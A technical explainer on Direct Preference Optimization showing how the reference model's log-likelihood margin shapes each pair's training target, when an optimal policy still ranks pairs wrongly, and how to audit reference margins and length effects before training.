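# How the reference model sets the reward margin in Direct Preference Optimization, and when that margin is wrong

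## Background: preference pairs, the reference model and the DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a rater preferred. Training widens the gap in probability between the preferred response and the other, and it measures that change against a frozen model, the reference model, which is usually the checkpoint from which training starts. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a more direct way to reach the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reference model comes from the RLHF objective.

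### Log-likelihood and supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens written so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole response y is the product of these token probabilities, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

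π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Suppose a response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. The probability of the response is their product, 0.09. This product becomes unmanageably small for responses of ordinary length, so software adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead: −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41. The sum is the log-likelihood of the response, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Longer responses tend to have lower log-likelihoods simply because they have more tokens. For example, a 200-token response in which every token has probability 0.5 has a log-likelihood of about −139 nats.

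A model can score any text in one pass, including a response it did not write. DPO relies on this because the two responses in a pair often come from other models.

Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a model that continues documents rather than one that answers questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, answers in two sentences and stops. Further training normally starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to raise the log-likelihood of each response, token by token. The resulting model follows instructions in a stable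 format.

SFT only gives the model examples to imitate. Preference training also shows it which of two plausible answers is better and what to avoid, and it compares whole responses instead of single tokens.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In the original setting, the SFT model writes both responses and a person picks one. This kind of data is appealing largely because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. In many recent datasets, another language model makes the choice.

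A pair records an ordering and nothing about its strength. To learn from orderings one needs a model of how they arise, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It supposes that every response has a score, its reward r(x, y), and that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends on the difference:

p(y⁺ ≻ y⁻ | x) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

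A reward gap of 1.1 gives σ(1.1) ≈ 0.75, so about 75% of raters prefer the first response. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%, and a gap of zero gives an even split. The gap is the log-odds of the preference, so a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of log(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.1.

Only the difference between the two responses' rewards affects the prediction, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and the level of a reward has no meaning of its own. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a post-training recipe from Amazon, reports scores from a single reward model on several public preference datasets. In one dataset the chosen responses averaged 17.06 and the rejected ones 12.08; in another the averages were −4.23 and −8.41. The levels differ by more than 20 points, but the gaps, 4.98 and 4.18, are similar. DPO is possible because shifting all the rewards for a prompt by the same amount leaves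 the predictions unchanged.

The Bradley–Terry model is still an assumption. For example, it cannot represent a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can produce that cycle.

### The objective and its penalty

RLHF, in the form that Rafailov and colleagues took as their starting point, has three phases. The first is SFT. In the second, developers fit a reward model to preference pairs by maximum likelihood under Bradley–Terry. In the third, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model, now called the policy, to maximise

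E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ πref )

The first term is the average reward of the responses that the policy π generates. The second is a penalty for differing from the reference model πref. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log π(y | x) − log πref(y | x) over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The positive coefficient β is the penalty per nat of divergence.

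The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained on comparisons between responses of a particular kind, mostly text that the SFT model or a similar model would generate. Its scores for very different text are extrapolations, and some of the highest will be mistakes. Reinforcement learning optimises for high scores, so it can push the policy towards those mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues give this reason and add that the penalty preserves variety and stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. Lambert makes the more general point that the learned reward is at best a proxy, and that optimising a proxy without restraint goes wrong.

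Neither reason requires the reference model to be a good judge of responses. The penalty uses the model to define the region where the reward is treated as trustworthy. Nothing in the objective requires or ensures that the model's probabilities rank two particular answers sensibly.

### What DPO replaced, and its use today

The third phase takes the most computation because its standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), has to generate new responses throughout training, score them with the reward model, and train another network to estimate expected reward. Rafailov and colleagues proposed dropping the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning, and training the policy directly on the preference pairs with a classification loss.

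The DPO paper's experiments supported replacing PPO with DPO, though no model in the paper had more than 6 billion parameters. One controlled test trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier standing in for the true reward. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the classifier. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 as judge preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting, and human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The dialogue results are weaker evidence about PPO, because the only PPO model tested there came from an outside source and did no better than Pythia-2.8B, a base model with no preference training.

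Developers adopted DPO within months. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models that used DPO or a variant.

DPO remains in use in open recipes of the past year, though usually alongside reinforcement learning and no longer in place of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts DPO between SFT and a final stage of reinforcement learning. For its reasoning models, it uses 200,000 prompts, with chosen responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's responses made the model worse, but pairing such responses with bad ones improved it on most tests. At 32 billion parameters, the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 75.8 to 81.9. Instruction following, measured by the IFEval benchmark, fell from 83.9 to 80.6 until reinforcement learning restored it. *Olmo Hybrid*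 (2026) reuses the Olmo 3 preference data for its instruction-tuned model, with DPO as the last of three stages.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a fully open Swiss model family, places DPO after reinforcement learning. This preference stage raised the average score on the team's development benchmarks from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Much of the work used online DPO, in which the current policy generates the responses during training and a judge model selects the pair. Starting from one SFT checkpoint with an IFEval score of 80.2, DPO on fixed pairs left the score at 80.0, while online DPO raised it to 86.1, about level with reinforcement learning at 85.8.

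Chang and colleagues, by contrast, chose reinforcement learning against a reward model over DPO because they thought the reward should be applied to the policy's own responses rather than to a fixed dataset. Online DPO also uses the policy's own responses, which is what separates it from the original. These teams therefore disagree mainly about where the responses should come from.

### From the objective to the loss

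The derivation starts from the penalised objective and asks which policy maximises it exactly. Lambert works through the algebra line by line. Writing the KL term as an average and dividing through by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, for each prompt, of the policy's average value of

log [ π(y | x) / πref(y | x) ] − r(x, y)/β

The reward can move inside the logarithm, where it multiplies πref by exp(r/β). The product πref · exp(r/β) is positive but does not sum to one over all responses, so one divides it by its sum,

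Z(x) = Σ πref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ), summed over every possible y,

and obtains a proper probability distribution:

π*(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy. By Gibbs' inequality, the first term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So the optimal policy is π*, which is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

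Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1.1 and 2.2, and that β = 1. The exponentials of the rewards are about 1, 3 and 9. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives weights of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9, which sum to Z = 2.4. The optimal policy therefore produces A with probability 0.25 and B and C with probability 0.375 each. Without the penalty, it would always produce C because C has the highest reward.

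For a real model nobody can carry out this calculation. With a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens there are more than 10⁵¹ different responses of ten tokens, and Z(x) sums over all of them and over every longer response too. Rafailov and colleagues got round the obstacle by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log [ π*(y | x) / πref(y | x) ] + β · log Z(x)

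In the example, the recovered reward is log(0.375/0.1) + log 2.4 ≈ 1.32 + 0.88 = 2.2 for C and 0.22 + 0.88 = 1.1 for B. Under Bradley–Terry, the preference probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards, and the intractable Z(x) cancels in that difference because it depends only on the prompt. For C against B, the difference is 1.32 − 0.22 = 1.1, so 75% of raters prefer C. The optimal policy still produces the two equally often because the reference model sets a different baseline for each.

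It remains to put the trainable policy πθ in the place of π* and to choose its parameters so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. That is the DPO loss:

L(θ) = −E log σ( β · log [ πθ(y⁺ | x) / πref(y⁺ | x) ] − β · log [ πθ(y⁻ | x) / πref(y⁻ | x) ] )

The average is over the pairs in the dataset. The loss has the same form as the logistic loss that RLHF uses to fit a reward model, but with the response's implicit reward, β · log(πθ/πref), in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this substitution loses no generality under mild assumptions. Any reward function can be put in this form by adding a term that depends only on the prompt, and adding that term changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

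The theorem concerns what the implicit reward can represent. The algebra links the implicit reward to the raters' own reward only at the exact optimum, so the two may differ when a policy is trained for a limited time on a limited set of pairs.

Computing the loss takes four log-likelihoods per pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model. Lambert gives the loss in a few lines of code. Because the reference model is frozen, its log-likelihoods never change, so a developer can compute them for the whole dataset before the first update and then remove the model from memory.

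## Reading the loss as a margin

The DPO loss combines four log-likelihoods by subtraction, so the order of the subtractions is free. The formula in the previous section groups them by response: how far the policy has moved from the reference model on the chosen response, minus how far it has moved on the rejected one. Grouping them by model instead gives

Δθ = log πθ(y⁺ | x) − log πθ(y⁻ | x), the policy margin

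Δref = log πref(y⁺ | x) − log πref(y⁻ | x), the reference margin

loss on one pair = −log σ( β(Δθ − Δref) )

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published with the method already subtracts in this order.

Suppose the policy gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −120 and the rejected one −110, while the reference model gives them −125 and −110. Then Δθ = −10 and Δref = −15, so the relative margin is 5 nats. With β = 0.1, the implicit reward margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, compared with 0.69 for an exact copy of the reference model. The policy has therefore improved by DPO's measure, although it still gives the rejected response the higher likelihood.

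Only Δθ changes during training, and *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) describes the reference term as a constant offset for each example. *LSC-DPO* (2026) adds that how training behaves depends on the product of β and the relative margin, so a shift of 5 nats at β = 0.1 counts as much as a shift of 1 nat at β = 0.5.

The margin form also shows that the loss does not depend on the absolute level of the two likelihoods. If both of the policy's log-likelihoods in the example fell by 100 nats, the loss would still be 0.47. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that both responses can lose probability even as their ratio shifts toward the preferred response.

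### The gradient weight

Training changes Δθ according to the slope of the loss, which is

−β · σ( −β(Δθ − Δref) )

The minus sign in front means that training on a pair always pushes its policy margin up. The size of the push depends on the gradient weight, σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)), which lies between 0 and 1. This weight is the probability, according to the implicit reward, that a rater would have picked the rejected response. In the example it is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. It approaches 1 when the implicit reward is much higher for the rejected response, and 0 when it is much higher for the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler method without this weight can make the language model degenerate.

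### The target on one pair

Where does the push stop? With a single label it never does, because the loss keeps falling as Δθ rises. Raters disagree, however, and a large enough dataset contains labels in both directions. Suppose a share p of raters prefer the chosen response, and write z for the implicit reward margin β(Δθ − Δref). The average loss over the raters is

−p · log σ(z) − (1 − p) · log σ(−z)

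Its derivative with respect to z is σ(z) − p. The derivative is zero when σ(z) = p, which means z = log(p/(1−p)), and since the average loss is convex there is no other minimum. Putting β(Δθ − Δref) back in place of z and solving for the policy margin gives the target:

Δθ* = Δref + log(p/(1−p)) / β

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) prove this for both DPO and RLHF in Theorem 3.1 of *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, where they state it as a ratio of probabilities. The result is the same for both because, under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of the preference equal the reward gap, and the RLHF optimum adds that gap divided by β to the reference margin.

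If three quarters of raters prefer the chosen response (p = 0.75) and β = 0.1, the log-odds are log 3 ≈ 1.1, and dividing by β gives 11 nats. On a pair with Δref = −15, the target is therefore −4. The reference model makes the rejected response about 3.3 million times as likely as the chosen one. The optimal policy reduces that ratio by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, but still makes the rejected response about 55 times as likely. The policy therefore ranks the pair wrongly even though DPO has fitted the raters' preferences perfectly.

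The policy margin settles there because the gradients from the two kinds of label cancel. At the target, each label for the chosen response has a gradient weight of 0.25 and each label against it has a weight of 0.75, but there are three times as many labels for it.

In general the target is negative, and the optimal policy ranks the pair wrongly, whenever

p < σ( −βΔref )

For Δref = −15 and β = 0.1 the threshold is σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82, so a majority of 75% is too small. The threshold climbs quickly, and reference margins on real pairs are often larger than this one:

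| Reference margin (nats) | Share of raters needed for a correct ranking, β = 0.1 | Target when p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 62% | +6 |
| −15 | 82% | −4 |
| −30 | 95% | −19 |
| −50 | 99.3% | −39 |

The same threshold can be expressed as a loss. Chen and colleagues prove that a policy ranks a pair correctly exactly when its loss on that pair is no higher than −log σ(−βΔref), which is about 0.20 for Δref = −15 and β = 0.1. A policy at the target for p = 0.75 has a loss of −log 0.75 ≈ 0.29 on the chosen label, which is too high to rank the pair correctly. A policy with a loss below 0.20 would rank it correctly but predict more agreement among the raters than there is.

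How often the optimum would rank pairs wrongly depends heavily on p. Chen and colleagues used the target formula to compute an idealised ranking accuracy, the share of pairs that an exactly optimal policy would rank correctly. They did this on the validation set of AlpacaFarm, a dataset of preferences over instruction-following responses. As they varied β, the result ranged from 90% to 100% for Zephyr 7B DPO, with a median of 99%, and from 67% to 100% for Gemma 7B IT, with a median of 93%. Judging by these results, the formula seldom forces a wrong ranking. But where all the raters of a pair agreed, they set p just below 1, which produces a very large target and so almost always a correct ranking. A few raters can easily agree by chance on a pair that would split a larger group 75 to 25.

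### Single labels and the dispute over equivalence

Most datasets do not record p. Chen and colleagues note that the great majority use one rater per pair or publish only the majority's choice. Reading a single label as p = 1 would be a mistake because it makes the target infinite. The formula describes the policy that training would reach if the dataset had enough labels to show the disagreements among raters, either on the same pair or on pairs similar enough for the model to treat alike.

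Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same formula. They show that the RLHF optimum ranks a pair wrongly or ties it when Δref is at or below minus the reward gap divided by β, which is the condition above in units of reward. In that case, they argue, DPO and RLHF optimise fundamentally different objectives. The RLHF optimum for Δθ is zero or negative, whereas the DPO loss on a labelled pair always falls as Δθ rises, so no finite Δθ minimises it.

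The argument compares DPO on one-sided labels with RLHF on the raters' true reward. One-sided labels make the DPO optimum infinite on every pair, including those where the reference margin is positive. They would do the same to RLHF, because a reward model fit to the same labels with the same logistic loss would have an infinite reward gap. When the labels match the true shares of raters who prefer each response, Chen and colleagues' theorem gives both methods the same finite target, whatever its sign. Yang and colleagues say in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds for either sign. They are still right about the narrower point that the loss can fall while the policy margin lies between Δref and zero, where the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

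### The same implicit reward from any reference

Under the target formula, two policies can have the same implicit reward margin but different policy margins. Suppose two developers train on the pair with p = 0.75 and β = 0.1, one using a reference model with Δref = −15 and the other using one with Δref = +5. At the optimum, both policies have an implicit reward margin of 1.1, which matches the raters exactly. Their policy margins are −4 and +16, so the full 20-nat difference between the reference models remains after training.

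This holds for any reference model with full support, meaning that it gives every possible response a probability above zero. Full support is the only condition on the reference model in Rafailov and colleagues' theorem on what the implicit reward can represent. In theory, DPO can therefore learn the raters' preferences even with a poor reference model, though the policy has to add those preferences to a bad starting margin.

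One can write the error explicitly. Let m be the margin that the reference model ought to have by some outside standard, and let e be its error, so that Δref = m + e. Then

Δθ* = m + e + log(p/(1−p)) / β

The full error e carries over into the policy. More raters would improve the estimate of p, and a different β would change the size of the last term, but neither would change e. The error also doesn't have to involve a wrong sign. If raters are evenly split between two responses and the reference model's log-probabilities for them differ by 40 nats, the optimal policy's log-probabilities will also differ by 40 nats.

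The result assumes unlimited capacity, unlimited data and preferences that follow Bradley–Terry. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which capacity is limited. The policy chooses among three responses and has a single adjustable parameter, which raises the probability of one response as it lowers that of another. Starting from equal probabilities, and with ten comparisons of each pair, DPO raised the policy's average reward to 1.17. With an uneven number of comparisons, DPO reversed a preference and reduced the average reward to 0.895, below its starting value. When a policy cannot reach every pair's target, DPO trades the targets off against one another and gives the most weight to the most frequent pairs.

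More capacity does not help when the preferences do not fit Bradley–Terry. Wills and colleagues show that a fit requires the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A to sum to zero for every three responses. Cycles violate this triangle condition, but so do some consistent orderings. Suppose 75% of raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. Scores that fit the first two pairs place A 2.2 above C, which implies that 90% prefer A to C instead of 75%. If the dataset compares the three pairs equally often, the scores that minimise the loss predict about 68%, 68% and 82%. Wills and colleagues prove that, when preferences stay away from 0% and 100% and scores have a fixed bound, violating the triangle condition leaves a minimum excess loss that no increase in network size removes.

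When preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, there is generally no formula for the optimal policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that a unique optimum exists, but characterises it only through an equation that depends on how often each response appears in the comparisons. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which also does not assume Bradley–Terry, describes the optimal policy as the reference model modified according to the ratio between the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. In both papers the implicit reward is still a comparison with the reference model, so the starting margin still affects the policy without the Bradley–Terry assumption.

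### Three meanings of an accurate margin

People who call a DPO margin accurate may mean any of three things, and a pair's margin can be accurate in one sense but not the others.

People who call a margin correct may mean that the implicit reward margin equals the raters' log-odds, which is what DPO trains for. Reward accuracy is a weaker version of this criterion that considers only the sign. They may instead mean that the policy ranks the pair correctly, so that Δθ is positive. Chen and colleagues consider this more important in practice, because a deployed model generates responses from πθ and not from the ratio πθ/πref. Or they may mean that the reference margin is a baseline worth keeping, which is a judgement about the reference model that can't be made from the loss or the preference labels.

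The table shows how far the implicit reward and the ranking can diverge on a pair where 75% of raters prefer the chosen response, again with β = 0.1:

| Reference margin | Policy margin | Implicit reward margin | Matches the raters' 1.1? | Ranks the pair correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −4 | 1.1 | Yes | No |
| +5 | +16 | 1.1 | Yes | Yes |
| −15 | +5 | 2.0 | No, it predicts 88% | Yes |
| +15 | +10 | −0.5 | No, the sign is wrong | Yes |

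In the last row, the policy has moved in the wrong direction, from +15 to +10, and still ranks the pair correctly only because the reference model strongly favored the chosen response.

Theory gives guarantees for the implicit reward but not for the policy's ranking. Wills and colleagues prove that contextual preference accuracy, in effect reward accuracy over the whole population of raters and pairs, falls short of its best achievable value by at most √(2 × excess loss), where excess loss is the amount above the lowest possible loss. An excess of 0.005, for example, puts the model within 10 percentage points of the best achievable accuracy. They stress that this accuracy does not imply that the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, which also depends on the reference model. Chen and colleagues show that if the reference model already ranks a pair correctly, a loss of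 0.6 or less on that pair ensures that the policy does too. On a pair with Δref = −15 and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall to 0.20.

### The case for keeping the reference margin

One can defend a negative target as a correct result of the RLHF objective rather than a defect. If the raters' preference is weak and the reference margin is strongly negative, reversing the reference model's ranking would increase the divergence penalty by more than it increased the reward. Yang and colleagues want to change the objective, but they accept that the wrong ranking is the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence under RLHF.

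The defence is more convincing because a log-likelihood is summed over tokens, so longer responses tend to score lower. At 0.69 nats per token, a chosen response that is 22 tokens longer than the rejected one has a log-likelihood about 15 nats lower from length alone. A policy margin of −4 on such a pair need not be a failure. There are far more long answers than short ones, so a model can write good long answers most of the time even though each is less likely than some particular short answer. Chen and colleagues also warn that length can depress ranking accuracy. They report length-normalised figures beside the plain ones, but note that nobody knows how to generate text from length-normalised likelihoods.

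There is also some experimental support from Chen and colleagues, who trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO. At successive checkpoints, they tracked its ranking accuracy and its win rate on 500 responses judged by GPT-4. Both rose early in training. As the model's weights moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still declining. The researchers speculate that widening the margins too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining. If so, a policy that gave up the reference margin to rank every pair correctly might write worse responses. The experiment covers a single small model and measures distance in weights, so it supports staying close to the reference model in general more than it supports any particular Δref.

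In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) take a position in between. They think the reference model stabilises training where it agrees with the preference label, but introduces a misleading bias on pessimistic pairs.

The defence is weaker when the responses come from other models. The KL penalty averages over the policy's own responses, so a response with a log-likelihood of −300 contributes almost nothing to it, even if training raises that figure to −285. The RLHF objective therefore barely depends on the reference margin between two such responses, although its exact optimum does preserve that margin. But the DPO loss averages over the dataset and weights that pair the same as any other. Keeping Δref is easiest to justify for responses that the policy might plausibly write, and even then its usefulness depends on whether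 it reflects length and style or a mistake that the raters were trying to correct.

### The reference margin as a threshold

A simpler reading of the loss comes from Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post by one of Chen's co-authors. Cho replaces the logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is zero once a quantity passes a threshold and rises in a straight line below it. With equal coefficients on the policy and reference terms, and leaving out the common factor β, it is

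max( 0, Δref − Δθ )

Here Δref is the threshold that the policy margin has to clear. On a pessimistic pair the threshold is negative, so the policy can clear it and have a low loss while still ranking the pair incorrectly. On a pair that the reference model already ranks correctly, the policy has to rank it correctly by at least as large a margin.

It is wrong about the start of training. The policy usually begins as a copy of the reference model, so Δθ = Δref on every pair and the hinge loss is zero. Cho infers that the policy would learn almost nothing, and adds that the original DPO loss would also be very close to zero. But the DPO loss is logistic, so at that point it equals −log σ(0) = log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the gradient weight is σ(0) = 1/2. Every pair therefore begins with the same substantial weight, whatever its reference margin. Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) also observe in *Pre-DPO*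 that the weights are nearly uniform early in training, but their concern is that this makes poor use of the data.

Yang and colleagues prove that the DPO loss divided by β approaches the hinge loss max(0, Δref − Δθ) as β goes to infinity. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' code, the loss is far from that limit. The gradient weight is 0.9 when the policy margin is 22 nats below the reference margin and 0.1 when it is 22 nats above, so the weight falls gradually over 44 nats instead of dropping sharply at the reference margin.

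Training continues past Δref. The target is Δref + log(p/(1−p))/β, which is 11 nats above Δref in the running example. The target equals Δref only when raters are evenly split.

Cho also concludes that DPO learns mostly from pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. That conclusion depends on giving Δref a separate coefficient larger than β. In the original loss the two coefficients are equal and the gradient weight depends only on the relative margin, so a pair with Δref = −15 and a pair with Δref = +15 receive the same weight if the policy has moved 5 nats on each. Ordinary DPO does favor pairs with higher reference margins when the policy starts from a different model than the reference. For a given policy margin, a higher reference margin then produces a larger weight, which is why Pan and colleagues describe the reference model as a data weight adjuster.

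Δref is better understood as the policy margin at which the gradient weight is one half. The weight falls as the policy margin grows. On a pessimistic pair Δref is negative, so the weight drops below one half while the policy still ranks the pair wrongly.

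## Measuring the reference's margins before training

A developer can compute Δref for every pair before training to see which targets DPO will set. Each pair needs two forward passes, one per response, and no gradients. UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of model-written responses that GPT-4 scored, has about 61,000 training pairs, so computing Δref for all of them takes about 122,000 passes. Training code that stores the reference log-likelihoods in advance already runs these passes, so computing Δref takes only one more subtraction per pair.

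Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, score whole datasets in a similar way to decide which pairs to train on. They use an aligned model and its reference, which takes four passes per pair, and they note that this computation is done only once and that later experiments can reuse the stored results. Their score cannot replace Δref because it is an implicit reward margin, and pairs with very different reference margins can have the same implicit reward margin.

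### Scoring and inspecting the pairs

The scores are useful only if they match what the training code will compute. Both responses need the same prompt template as in training. The sum should cover only the response, including the end-of-turn marker if the training loss includes it. Truncation needs particular care because it can make a response look more likely than it is. Yuan and colleagues, for example, trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens on prompt and response together. If such a limit cuts off the last 100 tokens of a response, the sum omits their log-likelihoods, which are negative, and the total is too high.

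The simplest summary is the share of pessimistic pairs, which is one minus the reference model's ranking accuracy if there are no exact ties. A random sample of 1,000 pairs estimates this share to within about 3 percentage points. The share doesn't measure how large the margins are. If half the margins in one dataset are −1 and half in another are −100, the shares are the same. The standard deviation of Δref, or its 5th and 95th percentiles, will distinguish the two datasets.

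Multiplying the reference margins by β puts them in the units of the loss. By the threshold in the previous section, a 75% majority of raters is too small to produce a correct ranking at the optimum when βΔref is below −1.1, and a 90% majority is too small below −2.2. These cutoffs correspond to reference margins of −11 and −22 nats with β = 0.1, and −110 and −220 nats with β = 0.01. The number of pairs below each cutoff better indicates how much the reference model will hinder training than the number below zero.

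It also helps to know how much of each margin comes from length. Write n⁺ and n⁻ for the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and a⁺ and a⁻ for their average log-likelihoods per token. Then Δref = n⁺a⁺ − n⁻a⁻, which splits exactly into two parts:

Δref = ½(a⁺ + a⁻)(n⁺ − n⁻) + ½(n⁺ + n⁻)(a⁺ − a⁻)

The first part is zero when the responses are equally long, and the second is zero when their tokens are equally likely on average. Four invented pairs show how differently the same kind of margin can arise:

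| Pair | Chosen response | Rejected response | Δref | Part from length | Part from token likelihood | βΔref at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 tokens at −0.5 | 200 tokens at −0.5 | −50 | −50 | 0 | −5 |
| B | 120 tokens at −0.6 | 120 tokens at −0.5 | −12 | 0 | −12 | −1.2 |
| C | 150 tokens at −0.5 | 250 tokens at −0.5 | +50 | +50 | 0 | +5 |
| D | 200 tokens at −0.4 | 180 tokens at −0.5 | +10 | −9 | +19 | +1 |

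A and B are both pessimistic, but only in B does the reference model assign the chosen response a lower average likelihood per token than the rejected one. Over a whole dataset, the squared correlation between Δref and n⁺ − n⁻ is the share of the variance in Δref explained by a linear dependence on the length difference. The share of pessimistic pairs among those with responses of nearly equal length is a useful second check. The split between length and token likelihood is only arithmetic, because the two are not independent. The later tokens of a long answer are often easier to predict, which raises the answer's average likelihood per token.

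Finally, someone should read the pairs at both ends of the distribution. Chen and colleagues print several for Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of conversations in which crowdworkers compared two replies. In one, a user says they will check a VPN provider on a review site. The chosen reply is about 150 words of advice on comparing providers, and the rejected reply is "You're welcome." Δref is −457.6, so at β = 0.1, βΔref is about −46, which no realistic majority for the chosen reply could overcome. This value is extreme but believable, because it is about 3 nats per word of the longer reply.

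At the other end, a user asks how to make twice-baked potatoes. The chosen reply describes them in one sentence, the rejected reply is "What is a twice-baked potato?", and Δref is +675.9. That figure can't be right for the printed text. No log-likelihood exceeds zero, so the rejected reply, which has about eight tokens, would need a log-likelihood of −676 or lower, or about −84 nats per token. Uniform guessing over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives −10.8 per token. Either the model scored text other than what the paper shows or the scoring went wrong. A margin like this is a reason to check the formatting before concluding that the reference model is at fault.

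### How often reference models rank pairs wrongly

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for ten models that could serve as references, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter models such as Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. Some were base models and some had gone through supervised fine-tuning. They sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset and computed accuracy twice, once from the summed log-likelihood that DPO uses and once from the average log-likelihood per token. Random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the lowest and highest of the ten results on the datasets that contain pairs.

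| Dataset | Origin of the preferences | Accuracy from the sum | Accuracy from the average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, test | Crowdworkers | 45.5–46.7% | 49.5–52.9% |
| AlpacaFarm, validation | Several human raters per pair | 40.2–42.1% | 49.8–54.5% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test | Votes on Reddit | 23.4–24.8% | 40.6–44.9% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, training | Votes on Reddit | 35.1–35.6% | 56.3–59.3% |
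| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J Pairwise, training | Synthetic | 65.9–78.9% | 81.5–94.3% |

On the three datasets with human preferences, the sum favors the preferred response less than half the time. Averaging per token removes most of the shortfall, which suggests that length causes it. On HH-RLHF and AlpacaFarm, the average's accuracy is close to chance. Apart from length, then, the reference models don't systematically favor rejected responses on these datasets, and the sign of Δref carries little information about which response people prefer.

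The two Stanford Human Preferences rows differ by about 11 points on the sum and by more on the average, far more than sampling error can explain. An audit of the test split would have given inaccurate results for the training split, so a developer should score the pairs that training will use.

Chen and colleagues also report accuracies of 1.3% to 1.7% on UltraFeedback for these models. Each prompt in the full dataset has four responses, and these accuracies are the share of prompts for which the model puts all four in the right order, not the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Random ordering would succeed one time in 24, or 4.2%, so the models are again below chance.

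*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested two SFT models on the validation set of a pairwise version of UltraFeedback, before any preference training. A Mistral 7B model ranked 43.5% of the pairs correctly and Tulu 2 7B ranked 43.9%, so both were pessimistic on about 56% of pairs.

Yuan and colleagues scored the full UltraFeedback training split with three versions of Llama 3 8B: the base model, one trained with SFT, and one trained with SFT and then SimPO, a preference-training method that needs no reference model. The stronger versions were pessimistic less often, and their distributions of Δref were shifted toward higher values, but even the SimPO version was pessimistic on about 45% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a better reference model helps but cannot remove the problem.

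Part of that 45% may come from how Δref was measured. SimPO trains on the average log-likelihood per token, whereas Yuan and colleagues computed Δref from the sum. A model can learn to give the chosen response a higher average than the rejected one and still give it a lower sum because the chosen response is longer. This doesn't make the model a better DPO reference, since DPO also uses the sum, but it does mean that the figure understates how well SimPO had taught the model to tell the responses apart.

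### Common text and good text

If pretraining and SFT succeeded perfectly, the reference model would be perfectly calibrated, meaning that the probability it gives a response would equal how often that response follows the prompt in text like its training data. Its reference margin could still be badly miscalibrated, because raters judge whether an answer is good rather than whether it is common.

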